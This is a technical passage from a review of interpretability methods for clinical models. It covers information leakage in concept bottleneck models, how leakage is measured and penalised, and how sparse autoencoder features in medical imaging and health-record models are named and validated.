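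Joint training encourages this kind of packing. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the four scores add an average of 0.164 to the concept loss compared with perfect scores of 0 and 1, while knowing the outcome lowers the outcome loss by 0.693. Packing therefore lowers the total loss for any concept weight λ below about 4.2. A larger λ only pushes the packed scores closer to 0 and 1. With scores of 0.001 and 0.002 for absent findings, and 0.998 and 0.999 for present ones, packing lowers the total loss up to a λ of about 460, provided the final step can still tell the scores apart.

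Researchers first demonstrated the problem in 2021. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to show that an accurate concept predictor may rely on parts of the image unrelated to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the final step use information about other concepts or the outcome. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the final step.

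Rounding would remove all the leakage in the example above, but it doesn't always work. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues still found some leakage with rounded scores. This can happen when a network's mistakes carry information, for example if it tends to wrongly report an enlarged heart in patients who will be readmitted. A final step trained on the true concept values can't learn to exploit those mistakes, which is why independent training with rounded scores is the usual leak-free baseline.

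### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues measure leakage as I(ĉ; y | c), the quantity in the example. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the scores, then taking the difference in average log loss. On synthetic data with known amounts of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell with the true values. A few were negative, which conditional mutual information cannot be, so small estimates from small datasets are weak evidence of leakage.

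Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores instead. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the outcome:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the same comparison for pairs of concepts, so it is positive when two predicted scores share more information than the two true findings do. In the X-ray example, CTL is 1, its maximum.

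CTL and Makonnen's measure can disagree. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ)

CTL subtracts the last term, which is what the score loses by describing its own concept badly. Suppose the "enlarged heart" score actually tracks fluid in the lungs, and both findings predict the outcome equally well. CTL is then zero, even though the score is named after the wrong finding. ICL would reveal the swap if lung fluid is also on the list of concepts. Otherwise, only the conditional measure or a check of concept accuracy would reveal it.

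Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on computer-generated images of colored objects, one with ten times the concept weight of the other. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced all the predicted scores with the true concept values, the model with the higher concept weight kept its accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points.

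Across models trained on eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was weakest on the only medical dataset, skin lesions labeled with 18 visual concepts, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation between models. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, compares how well learned and true concepts predict one another. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy on the skin lesion dataset was −0.06, and it is well above zero even for bottlenecks that can't leak.

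Parisini and colleagues then used the two scores to look for causes:

- *Weak concept supervision.* Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and above a λ of about 10 training often failed.
- *Scores with too much room.* Leakage was higher when the network passed on unbounded scores rather than probabilities.
- *A final step that is too simple.* When the outcome depended on the concepts non-linearly, a linear final step increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because the network did part of the calculation inside the scores.
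- *Missing concepts.* Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

In medicine, people choose a linear final step so that doctors can read its weights. The third cause is a problem here because those weights may apply to distorted scores.

### Penalties that restrict the scores

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the standard design does not restrict the information a concept score can carry. The training loss requires each score to predict its concept but has no term that excludes other information, so in principle a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

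To reduce this extra information, the minimal concept bottleneck model makes each score predictable from its concept alone. The encoder produces a value μ_j for concept j, and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The loss includes a penalty proportional to (μ_j − target)², where the target for a yes-or-no finding is +3 if the finding is present and −3 if it is absent. This reduces I(ĉ_j; x | c_j), the information the score carries about the image beyond its own concept.

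The noise is essential because without it, the network could encode the outcome in differences so small that the penalty would be negligible. With the noise, the network has to place the two values for a hidden yes-or-no fact two units apart, each one unit from the target, for the final step to read that fact correctly 84% of the time.

The team measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about unlisted factors, such as wall color, that the concept scores removed beyond what the true concepts remove. MPI3D and Shapes3D are image collections in which every such factor is known.

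| | MPI3D: leakage / accuracy (%) | Shapes3D: leakage / accuracy (%) | Bird species: leakage / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 45.5 / 100.0 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Minimal bottleneck, light penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Minimal bottleneck, heavy penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

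The ordinary bottleneck predicts an object's shape almost perfectly, even though the concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 25 to 30%. Nearly all of its success on the first two collections therefore comes from leakage. The concepts for the bird photographs are much more informative, leaving less additional information to leak.

With the light penalty on Shapes3D, the concept scores still leak information, although measured leakage is only 2.5%. The model reaches 100% accuracy, while the listed concepts support only about 30%, so its scores must still carry the answer. The leakage figure covers only the wall and floor colors, so it misses the leaked shape. Any measurement based on a list of suspected factors can miss leakage from factors that aren't on the list.

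Moreau and colleagues add a leakage penalty of a different kind to their model for news articles, called f-CBM. It takes the difference inside CTL and squares it:

L_leak = ([I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))²

Estimating mutual information usually requires sorting scores into bins, which provides no gradient for training. The method instead uses smooth density curves, and it phases in the penalty so that the network learns the concepts first. It also replaces the linear final step with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class.

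Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although none of these topics has much to do with athletics. Later, the scores for the three topics had nearly the same distribution. In an ablation, the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The penalty also reduced ICL, which it doesn't target.

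The penalty has the same limitation as CTL. It matches the amount of information about the outcome, so it does not penalize a score that loses some of its own concept's information and gains an equal amount from another source. On bird photographs with the larger backbone, independent training produced less leakage than f-CBM (0.025 against 0.045). Nobody has yet reported results for f-CBM on clinical data.

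### Post-hoc bottlenecks and concepts learned elsewhere

Besides leaking information beyond its concept, a score can be wrong about the concept itself. This is a particular risk for bottlenecks added to an already trained network, because their concept examples often come from another dataset. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of concept directions faithful if it recovers the true concepts on the images the model will classify.

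Classification accuracy can't establish that concept scores measure what their names say. In tests, random directions classified images almost as well as directions learned from real concepts. Suppose the network's representations z vary along only m dimensions, so that z = Uq for a fixed matrix U and a shorter list q. A matrix P of K random directions gives the scores s = PUq. If K is at least m, then q = (PU)⁺s, where ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse used for transition matrices. The final step can then rebuild z from the meaningless scores and classify it as before. Since m is often far smaller than the number of entries in z, a fairly short concept list may be enough to rebuild z.

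The team measured faithfulness directly, using artificial images of single objects with known shapes, colors and textures. They compared two versions of the final step, one trained on the concept scores and one that follows a fixed rule, which gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right.

| How the concepts were learned | Concept accuracy | Accuracy, trained final step | Accuracy, fixed rule |
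|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different-looking images, true labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Same images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Same images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Same images, labels from an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The directions in the second row had a concept accuracy of 0.98 on the different-looking images themselves. A hospital that validated its concepts only on the dataset they came from would see this score and then a perfect final accuracy, so it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

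Random labeling errors did little harm because they cancel out during training. The detector's errors, however, were systematic, and it often missed concepts that were present. Its concept accuracy still looked respectable because most concepts are absent from most images. With the fixed rule, classification accuracy was barely above the 3% expected from guessing among 36 classes.

The results of Schmalwasser and colleagues also show that perfect concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, and that a low leakage score doesn't mean the concepts are right. The directions in the first row recovered every concept, yet one leakage measure was higher for them (0.56) than for those learned from different-looking images (0.41). Conditional information, the measure used by Makonnen and colleagues, was tiny and almost the same for both.

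Their warning test needs no concept labels from the new population. It trains a classifier to distinguish the representations of the concept images from those of the images the model will be used on. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance between the two sets is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), which is zero when the classifier guesses at random. The correlation between this distance and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on the artificial images and above 0.85 on bird photographs.

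A dermatology team could run the same test before applying concept directions learned from one clinic's photographs to another's. A large distance would be a reason to label some local images, but it wouldn't prove that the directions fail, since the clinics' cameras might differ in ways that don't affect the concepts. The test also assumes that both clinics define each concept the same way.

### A lung model with divided channels

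Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, built a bottleneck that assesses lung nodules on CT and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Radiologists had rated each nodule on six concepts: spiculation (spikes radiating from its edge), margin, roundness, lobulation, texture and how easy it is to see. The network splits its 384 channels into six groups of 64 and predicts each concept from its own group alone. A logistic regression then computes the malignancy score from the six concept probabilities.

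The model cuts a slice into 64 patches, and a learned gate closes about two thirds of them. The guarantee is that, for a fixed pattern of open and closed patches, nothing inside the closed ones can affect any concept score or the malignancy score. Parveen and Zia replaced the closed patches with noise or air in 15 trained models, and no score changed at all.

The guarantee doesn't cover the pattern of open and closed patches, because the gate computes it from the whole image. In an earlier version, filling the closed patches with air and recomputing the gate reopened all of them and changed the concept scores. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the open patches are clinically relevant. When the team retrained the model with shuffled concept and malignancy labels, the gate opened almost the same patches, because it had learned from radiologists' outlines where nodules are.

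The guarantee also does not cover leakage. One block computes all 384 channels from the same open patches, so the channels assigned to spiculation can still contain information about texture. Parveen and Zia tested this by predicting each concept from the other concepts' channels and subtracting the accuracy that correlations between the true ratings would produce. With an earlier training procedure, dividing the channels by concept lowered this excess accuracy by 0.024 in AUROC (95% interval 0.011 to 0.037), although the undivided model had shown no excess to begin with.

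In the final model the excess was 0.005, with an interval that includes zero. The team didn't train an undivided model with the final procedure, so how much the division helped there is unknown. The tests measure only leakage between concepts, not extra information about malignancy.

Neither feature made the model more accurate. Its AUROC of 0.843 matched that of the same design without gates and was below the 0.908 of an unrestricted convolutional network. Its concept scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the radiologists' ratings, so poor concept prediction is a bigger problem in this model than leakage between concepts.

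### Correcting a score that leaks

In the X-ray example, correcting the concept makes the model's predictions less accurate. In bottlenecks with unbounded scores, a correction commonly sets a concept's score to its 5th percentile for "absent" and its 95th for "present", as Almudévar and colleagues describe. Here, this rule sets every absent finding to 0.1 and every present one to 0.9. The model then predicts readmission for exactly the patients with enlarged hearts, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. A radiologist who confirmed that a heart was normal would change a score of 0.2 to 0.1 and make a correct prediction wrong.

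Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If information about spread has leaked into the grade score, a pathologist who corrects the grade also removes that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

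Experiments with real images and text show milder versions of this problem. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary bottlenecks could make more errors after correcting many concepts. In tests by Moreau and colleagues, f-CBM was the only model that kept improving as they corrected more concepts, while a rival with high leakage got worse.

When Parveen and Zia replaced the lung model's concept scores with radiologists' ratings, its overall AUROC rose from about 0.84 to 0.893 after five replacements, then fell to 0.890 after the sixth. In one of the five test groups, the corrections made the model worse, and in one run its AUROC fell from 0.876 with no corrections to 0.856 with all six. Leakage or unusual ratings in that group could explain this. The overall gain may also be overstated, because the same radiologists provided the malignancy labels and the concept ratings, and a radiologist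 who suspects cancer may rate spiculation higher.

If accuracy drops when correct values replace the predicted concept scores in an ordinary bottleneck, that is strong evidence of leakage, as long as the final step can use the true values. Leakage may still be present if accuracy improves. Parisini and colleagues suggest calculating leakage for each concept separately. A hospital would then know which scores are risky to edit.

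### Incomplete lists and the case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal because real concept lists are almost never complete. A list is complete if I(y; x | c) is zero, meaning that the image adds no information about the outcome once the concepts are known. When a list is incomplete, a model that uses only the concepts loses accuracy.

The main example uses photographs of 200 bird species and only 22 concepts. A strict, independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid that added 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate (mean AUROC 0.937, against 0.939 for the strict model). The hybrid also responded better to corrections.

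The hybrid owes this to an extra training term, which measures the error in the outcome after every concept score has its true value:

L_int = L_Y(f(ĉ with all concepts corrected), y)

Correcting the concept scores barely changed the predictions of large hybrids trained without this term. With it, the final step learns to use the corrected scores for what they describe and to get the remaining information from its other inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when the additional part of the representation contains everything about the outcome that the concepts miss, and changing one concept's own part affects the prediction only as much as that concept should.

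The argument is convincing on accuracy and correction, but less so on explanation. To show that the hybrid reasons like the strict model, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species and found that 4.3 of them matched on average, about the same as between two strict models. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and here they must matter a great deal, because the hybrid gained 26 percentage points from them. A list of the hybrid's top five concepts would therefore omit much of the reason for its answers.

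The hybrid also keeps most of its additional information in numbers that aren't labeled as concepts. This is closer to the residual in a post-hoc bottleneck than to the X-ray example, where a score called "enlarged heart" contains hidden information about readmission. Critics of leakage object mainly to hidden information in scores named after concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that well-controlled leakage about the outcome can help when concepts are missing, but that leakage from one concept into another is always undesirable.

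A hospital can find out which case it faces before training a bottleneck. Following the advice of Parisini and colleagues, it would train several classifiers, from simple to flexible, to predict the outcome from findings that clinicians have recorded, then compare the best of them with an unrestricted network that sees the images. For the skin lesions, the full list of 18 concepts predicted malignancy with 99.9% accuracy, and a shortened list with 84.0%. (A figure of 99.9% is so high that some of the concept labels may nearly restate the diagnosis.)

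If the recorded findings predict the outcome as well as the images do, leakage offers no lasting benefit and the critics are right to remove it. They are also right when doctors will treat the scores as the full explanation. If the findings predict the outcome much less well than the images do, the defenders have the better case, provided that the additional information is kept in separate numbers that corrections don't overwrite, the final step has been trained on corrected values, and doctors can see how much of each prediction comes from outside the named findings.

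Even then, the additional information may be a shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern as legitimate but regards it as a general problem of deep networks and doesn't try to address it. A model for collapsed lungs whose unnamed numbers encoded the presence of a chest tube could respond sensibly to corrections and still miss patients who had not yet been treated with one.

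## Splitting a representation into sparse features and naming them

A concept bottleneck can only use findings that someone chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features from the representations of many patients, without labels, and researchers then work out what each feature means. The learned features can include things that no expert would have thought to add, such as a placeholder date in the records, as well as features with no clinical meaning.

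### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE's encoder turns a representation z, with d numbers, into m raw activations:

u = W_E(z − b) + c

A sparsity rule then sets most of these to zero, which leaves the sparse code s. The decoder rebuilds the representation from s:

ẑ = Ws + b = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_m w_m + b

Each feature j has a fixed direction w_j, column j of the matrix W, and s_j measures how strongly the feature is active for this patient. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b and c to keep ẑ close to z. Without a sparsity rule, the network could copy z, because m is usually much larger than d.

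Researchers use three main rules:

- *A penalty.* The ReLU function replaces negative activations with zero, and the loss adds a charge for the rest: L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j s_j. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy of z.
- *Top-k selection.* The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.
- *A threshold.* A feature keeps its activation only if u_j exceeds a learned threshold θ_j. This variant goes by the name JumpReLU.

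Suppose z has two numbers, b is zero and W has three columns, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The code s = (0, 1.5, 2) rebuilds

1.5 × (0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 3.1)

The code (1.2, 3.1, 0) gives the same result and also has two active features, but (0, 1.5, 2) has a lower penalty because its activations add up to 3.5 rather than 4.3. Comparing penalties this way works only if the directions have similar lengths. If the third column were ten times longer, its activation could shrink from 2 to 0.2 and add little to the penalty, so teams either fix the lengths or include them in the penalty.

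The *expansion factor* is m/d, which is 1.5 in this example and 16 in two of the medical studies below. The number of *active features* is the count of non-zero entries in s, usually averaged over many inputs. A feature that never activates is *dead*. Researchers measure how well the SAE rebuilds z by the share of variance explained, 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖², which is R² applied to whole representations.

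### Whether single neurons mix unrelated concepts

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that a network's neurons don't each have a single meaning. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to "mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs". For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, in which features share neurons, would explain this. An SAE is meant to recover the features as separate directions in the network's activation space.

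Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this premise for language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each word fragment separately, form a set of features as sparse as an SAE's.

In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of *neuron poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He also argued that researchers had misread the early evidence from Inception v1. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

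Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model activates for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although these triggers look unrelated, the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

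Cammarata presents his essay as a working hypothesis, and his 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, supports the essay with tests of how sparse and predictable neurons are. For the sparsity test, the team kept only the most active neurons for each word fragment and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

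inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the same kind of test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions almost unchanged fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction may therefore require reading a great many of them.

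The challenge is weaker for most medical SAEs, which split a final embedding or the state passed between layers. Later weights can undo any mixing of those numbers, but an MLP neuron has its own non-linear step, so mixing it with others would change what the network computes. The 2026 studies examined general language and image models, so a clinical team would still have to check its own network's neurons, ideally before training an SAE.

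### Names from examples, labels and language models

A new feature has only a number, such as feature 1215. To name it, researchers usually look at the patients whose data activate it most and ask what those patients have in common. If the dataset has labels, researchers can also correlate the feature's activation with each label. When no label fits, a language model or an image-reading model can draft a description from the examples that activate the feature most.

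A description that fits the ten patients who activate a feature most strongly may not fit the next ten. The best check is to give someone the description and a set of new cases, then ask them to predict which cases activate the feature. If the description is good, their predictions should be much better than chance.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to MedCLIP, a network trained on chest X-rays and their reports. The SAE expands 512 numbers into 8,192 features, of which about 16 are active for a typical image and 30% are dead. It explains 98% of the variance.

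To see whether each feature matched a single finding, the team calculated its correlation ρ_j with each of 14 X-ray labels. They converted the correlations into shares, p_j = |ρ_j| / Σ_k |ρ_k|, and computed the entropy H = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j. A feature that correlated with only one label would have an entropy of 0, and one that correlated equally with all 14 would have an entropy of 3.81.

The average was 2.25 for the SAE features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own numbers, equivalent to an even spread over about 4.8 and 5.2 labels. On average, then, the SAE features were only slightly more specific to one label. Some spread is unavoidable because the labels overlap. For example, a feature that responded only to pneumonia would also correlate with the label for lung opacity.

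MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text, then drafted names from the X-rays that activated each feature most. To test each name, the team gave MedGemma the name and a balanced set of images and asked it to identify those that matched. Guessing would score 50%. MedGemma scored above 70% on 21 distinct names for SAE features, compared with two for the numbers in MedCLIP's original representation. Accuracy fell when the team shuffled the names among features, so the names carried information about their features.

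The comparison of 21 with two overstates the improvement, because the SAE has 16 times as many units to name, and 21 out of 8,192 is a smaller share than two out of 512. The team's density curves adjust for this difference and still favor the SAE, but by a smaller margin. MedGemma both wrote and checked the names, so its consistent mistakes could pass the test. Renzulli and colleagues say medical experts still need to validate the results.

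Several of the names also combine findings. One feature, with an accuracy of 73%, is named as a severe collapsed lung on the right with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". A radiologist would want to know whether the feature responds to the collapse or to the tubes, but this detection test can't distinguish the two unless the image set includes cases with only one of them.

### Searching for disease markers with sparse features

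*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used sparse features to look for early signs of disease. It trained SAEs on the representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and lab tests from 14,652 patients. This produced 343 features for the scans, 3,315 for the reports and 627 for the lab tests. It then tested each of the 4,285 features against 141 diagnoses that might appear one to four years after the scan.

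With 604,185 combinations to test, thousands would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Holland and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by the number of tests to get a threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. They found 4,463 associations with a higher risk of disease, involving 397 features. Without refitting the SAEs, they reproduced 69.3% of these associations in other patients from the original site and 74.3% at a second site. At an out-of-state site, where they tested only scan and report features, they reproduced 54.7%.

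Many of the associations match what doctors already know. A report feature for cirrhosis and enlarged veins predicted liver cancer, and the odds rose 2.45-fold for each standard deviation increase in activation. A feature for fluid in the abdomen was associated with 68 later diagnoses, but 54 of these associations disappeared after adjustment for related features and patient characteristics such as age and smoking. Across all features, 26.8% of the associations remained after this adjustment.

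The most widely predictive feature, I87, has no satisfactory name. It comes from the CT scans and was associated with 96 of the 141 diagnoses. Holland and colleagues reproduced 93 of these associations at the second site, and 52 survived adjustment at the original one. The feature correlates with earlier removal of the gallbladder, but this didn't explain its predictions. Holland and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned an unrecognized sign of disease. I87 could also reflect poor general health that the adjustment missed, since its associations span every disease group tested. Reproducing the associations at another hospital doesn't show which explanation is right.

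Other unnamed patterns were easier to identify. When reviewers looked at scans that activated feature I76, they saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the radiologists' reports had not consistently mentioned. Across 21 diseases, adding the ten best features for each disease to markers from the medical literature raised the mean AUROC on held-out patients from 0.749 to 0.774. A list of concepts written by experts would probably have missed some of the information behind that gain.

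### Features with a time window

In intensive care, a useful description often has to specify when something happened and which measurements changed. An ordinary SAE feature provides neither. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built both into the features themselves. Each of their 1,280 features has a short list of weighted variables and up to four time windows, called islands. A window centered on hour μ with width σ has the weight

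g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

With μ = 30 and σ = 4, the weight is 1 at hour 30, 0.61 at hour 34 and 0.14 at hour 38. For each 48-hour stay, a top-k rule keeps 128 of the 5,120 candidate windows. A second network then selects the windows that best reproduce the original model's prediction.

A language model used the patients' raw values to label the features. Four clinicians rated 30 of the labels for plausibility, with averages from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. These ratings measure whether a label makes medical sense, but checking whether it describes the right feature would take a detection test like the one in MedSAE.

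Yeo and colleagues also asked a language model to explain individual predictions, using either the features or importance scores for single measurements. A language-model judge preferred the feature-based version for its reasoning about clinical concepts in 33 of 50 cases, preferred the other version in 15, and rated two as ties. A panel of clinicians also tended to prefer the feature-based version on that question, although the two versions nearly tied on faithfulness. When the researchers removed the feature labels, the advantage was no longer clear, so the preference may have come mostly from the labels rather than the sparse features.

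### An atlas of half a million diagnosis histories

*TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of sparse features in a health-record model. The researchers used 5.1 million diagnoses, each dated by its first appearance, from 502,383 UK Biobank participants. They trained a small transformer to predict hidden diagnoses from the rest of a person's history. Its top guess was right 18.3% of the time, out of more than 1,100 possible diagnosis codes.

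The transformer has two layers and describes each event with 256 numbers. Antal and colleagues trained one SAE for each layer, each with 4,096 features and the threshold rule. Of the 8,192 features, 7,712 activated at least once. To test how much the SAEs preserved, the team replaced a layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the transformer.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
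| Features that activate | 3,663 | 4,049 |
| Active features per position | 15.1 | 20.9 |
| Variance explained (%) | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Top prediction unchanged (%) | 98.6 | 98.1 |

The last row may make the SAEs look better than they are. The test positions included birth dates and the markers at the start and end of each history, along with diagnoses. If the diagnoses were visible, as they were when the team collected the states for training the SAEs, predicting them was easy. A nearly identical transformer correctly predicted about 97% of visible diagnoses, so small errors in the rebuilt state would seldom change the transformer's top prediction. Agreement on hidden diagnoses would be a harder test.

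Antal and colleagues then used a computer to search for a simple rule that described when each feature activates, such as "the diagnosis is appendicitis and the patient is 30 or younger". They scored the rules on new participants with a weighted Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for one no better than chance. The median score was 0.699 across the 7,167 features with at least ten activations.

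Features that marked particular events were the easiest to describe with rules, with a median score of 1.00 across 2,037 features. Rules were much less accurate for features that depended on a patient's other diagnoses (0.51) or on their timing (0.32). Yet these are the features from which a clinician could learn something new, since a feature that only marks asthma adds nothing to the asthma code already in the record.

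A language model also wrote a description of each feature, without seeing the rules, and rated its confidence in each description. The median rule score was 0.56 for descriptions rated plausible but uncertain, 0.77 for those rated well supported, and 1.00 for the most confident group, which contained only 211 features. The ratings can help researchers decide which features to review first.

The team trained each SAE three times on the same transformer to see whether the same features recurred. They matched features by direction, activations and clinical description. Of the 18,802 features with at least 100 activations across the three fits, 53.0% had a match in at least one other fit and 36.8% belonged to groups found in all three.

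These percentages count a recurring feature once for every fit in which it appears. Counting each matched group once gives 12,597 distinct features, of which only 29.9% appeared in at least two fits and 17.7% in all three. A clinician who picked a feature from the combined list would therefore probably pick one that a new fit would not reproduce.

### Context that a diagnosis already implies

A feature that activates mostly in older patients may have nothing to do with age. If it responds to hip fractures, its patients will be old because hip fracture patients usually are. Antal and colleagues therefore calculated what each feature's diagnoses already imply. For feature f, they estimated the expected share of its activation in category b as

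Q_f(b) = Σ_t π_ft B_t(b)

where π_ft is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from diagnosis t, and B_t(b) is the share of all cases of that diagnosis in category b.

Suppose 75% of a feature's activation comes from hip fractures and 25% from appendicitis, and that 80% of the hip fractures and 8% of the appendicitis cases occur after age 70. Based on diagnoses alone, the expected share of activation after age 70 is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.62. If the observed share is also 62%, the label "old age" only restates the feature's diagnoses. An observed share of 95% would mean that the feature activates more for older patients than for younger ones with the same diagnoses.

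The team measured the gap with the total variation distance, ½ Σ_b |P_f(b) − Q_f(b)|, where P_f(b) is the observed share. In this example, the distance is ½(0.33 + 0.33) = 0.33. They then subtracted the gap that random sampling would produce, which is larger for features with few activations.

The comparison also showed context that the simple rules missed. Of the 2,037 features whose rules included only an event, 12.2% had a gap above 0.10 for timing or demographics. For example, a rule for asthma can score close to 1 because its feature activates for nearly every case, even if the feature activates more strongly in some patients than in others.

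### The reflux feature and the July 1 feature

One feature in layer 1 responds to acid reflux in patients who also have gastritis or duodenitis, inflammation of the stomach or upper bowel. Reflux events account for 98.6% of its activation. Patients with gastritis or duodenitis account for 99.6% of its activation, weighted by strength, compared with an expected 31.2%. The rule "reflux, and the patient has gastritis or duodenitis" scores 0.988.

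Another feature, in layer 0, activates on diagnoses dated July 1. Self-reported diagnoses account for 98.6% of its activation, probably because participants often remembered only the year, which the database records as July 1. The transformer received dates but not the source of each diagnosis, so it learned this recording convention from the dates alone. A researcher who found this feature in a disease model could easily mistake it for a summer peak in illness.

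Antal and colleagues tested their interpretations by editing patients' histories and running the unchanged transformer again. The edits either removed or added the context that should activate a feature.

| Feature | Context removed | Still active (%) | Context added | Became active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux with gastritis or duodenitis | Earlier diagnosis deleted | 68.0 | Earlier diagnosis inserted | 98.4 |
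| July 1 dates | Moved to June 15 | 0 | Moved to July 1 | 90.6 |
| Appendicitis in younger people | Age changed to 60 | 0 | Age changed to 20 | 96.1 |
| Asthma in spring | Moved to February | 74.2 | Moved to April | 80.5 |

The reflux feature stayed active in 87 of the 128 test records (68.0%), but 86 of those were unchanged because they had no earlier gastritis or duodenitis diagnosis to delete. Among the 42 edited records, it stayed active in only one. The spring asthma feature did worse. Three quarters of its events remained active in February, so "spring" in its name describes a tendency rather than a requirement.

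Editing tests what activates a feature. To test how a feature's direction affects the model's predictions, the team used *steering*. They hid a diagnosis, added the feature's direction to the transformer's state at that point, and recorded the change in the score for the correct diagnosis. They did this for the reflux, asthma and appendicitis features, with 128 patients for each. Adding a direction raised the score for its diagnosis, and subtracting it lowered the score. They did not steer the July 1 feature, so its effect on predictions is unknown.

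The steering results support only part of the reflux feature's name. Adding its direction also raised the reflux score in patients who had no recorded reflux and whose hidden diagnosis was something else. This is consistent with the direction representing reflux in general, and the test didn't measure whether gastritis made a difference. The feature also comes from the last layer, where little computation remains before the output. All three features were already inactive once the team hid the diagnosis, so subtracting their directions did not switch anything off. To show that the transformer relies on a feature, the team would have to remove it where it is naturally active.

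### Raw coordinates as an alternative

Antal and colleagues also built feature cards for simpler representations of the same states. The simplest kept each of the transformer's own numbers only when its absolute value was unusually large.

| Representation | Median rule score | Variance lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.699 | 0.2 |
| Thresholded coordinates | 0.751 | 80.9 |
| Thresholded principal components | 0.636 | 78.6 |
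| Learned dictionary with top-k selection | 0.300 | 7.5 |
| Random directions with top-k selection | 0.220 | 67.2 |

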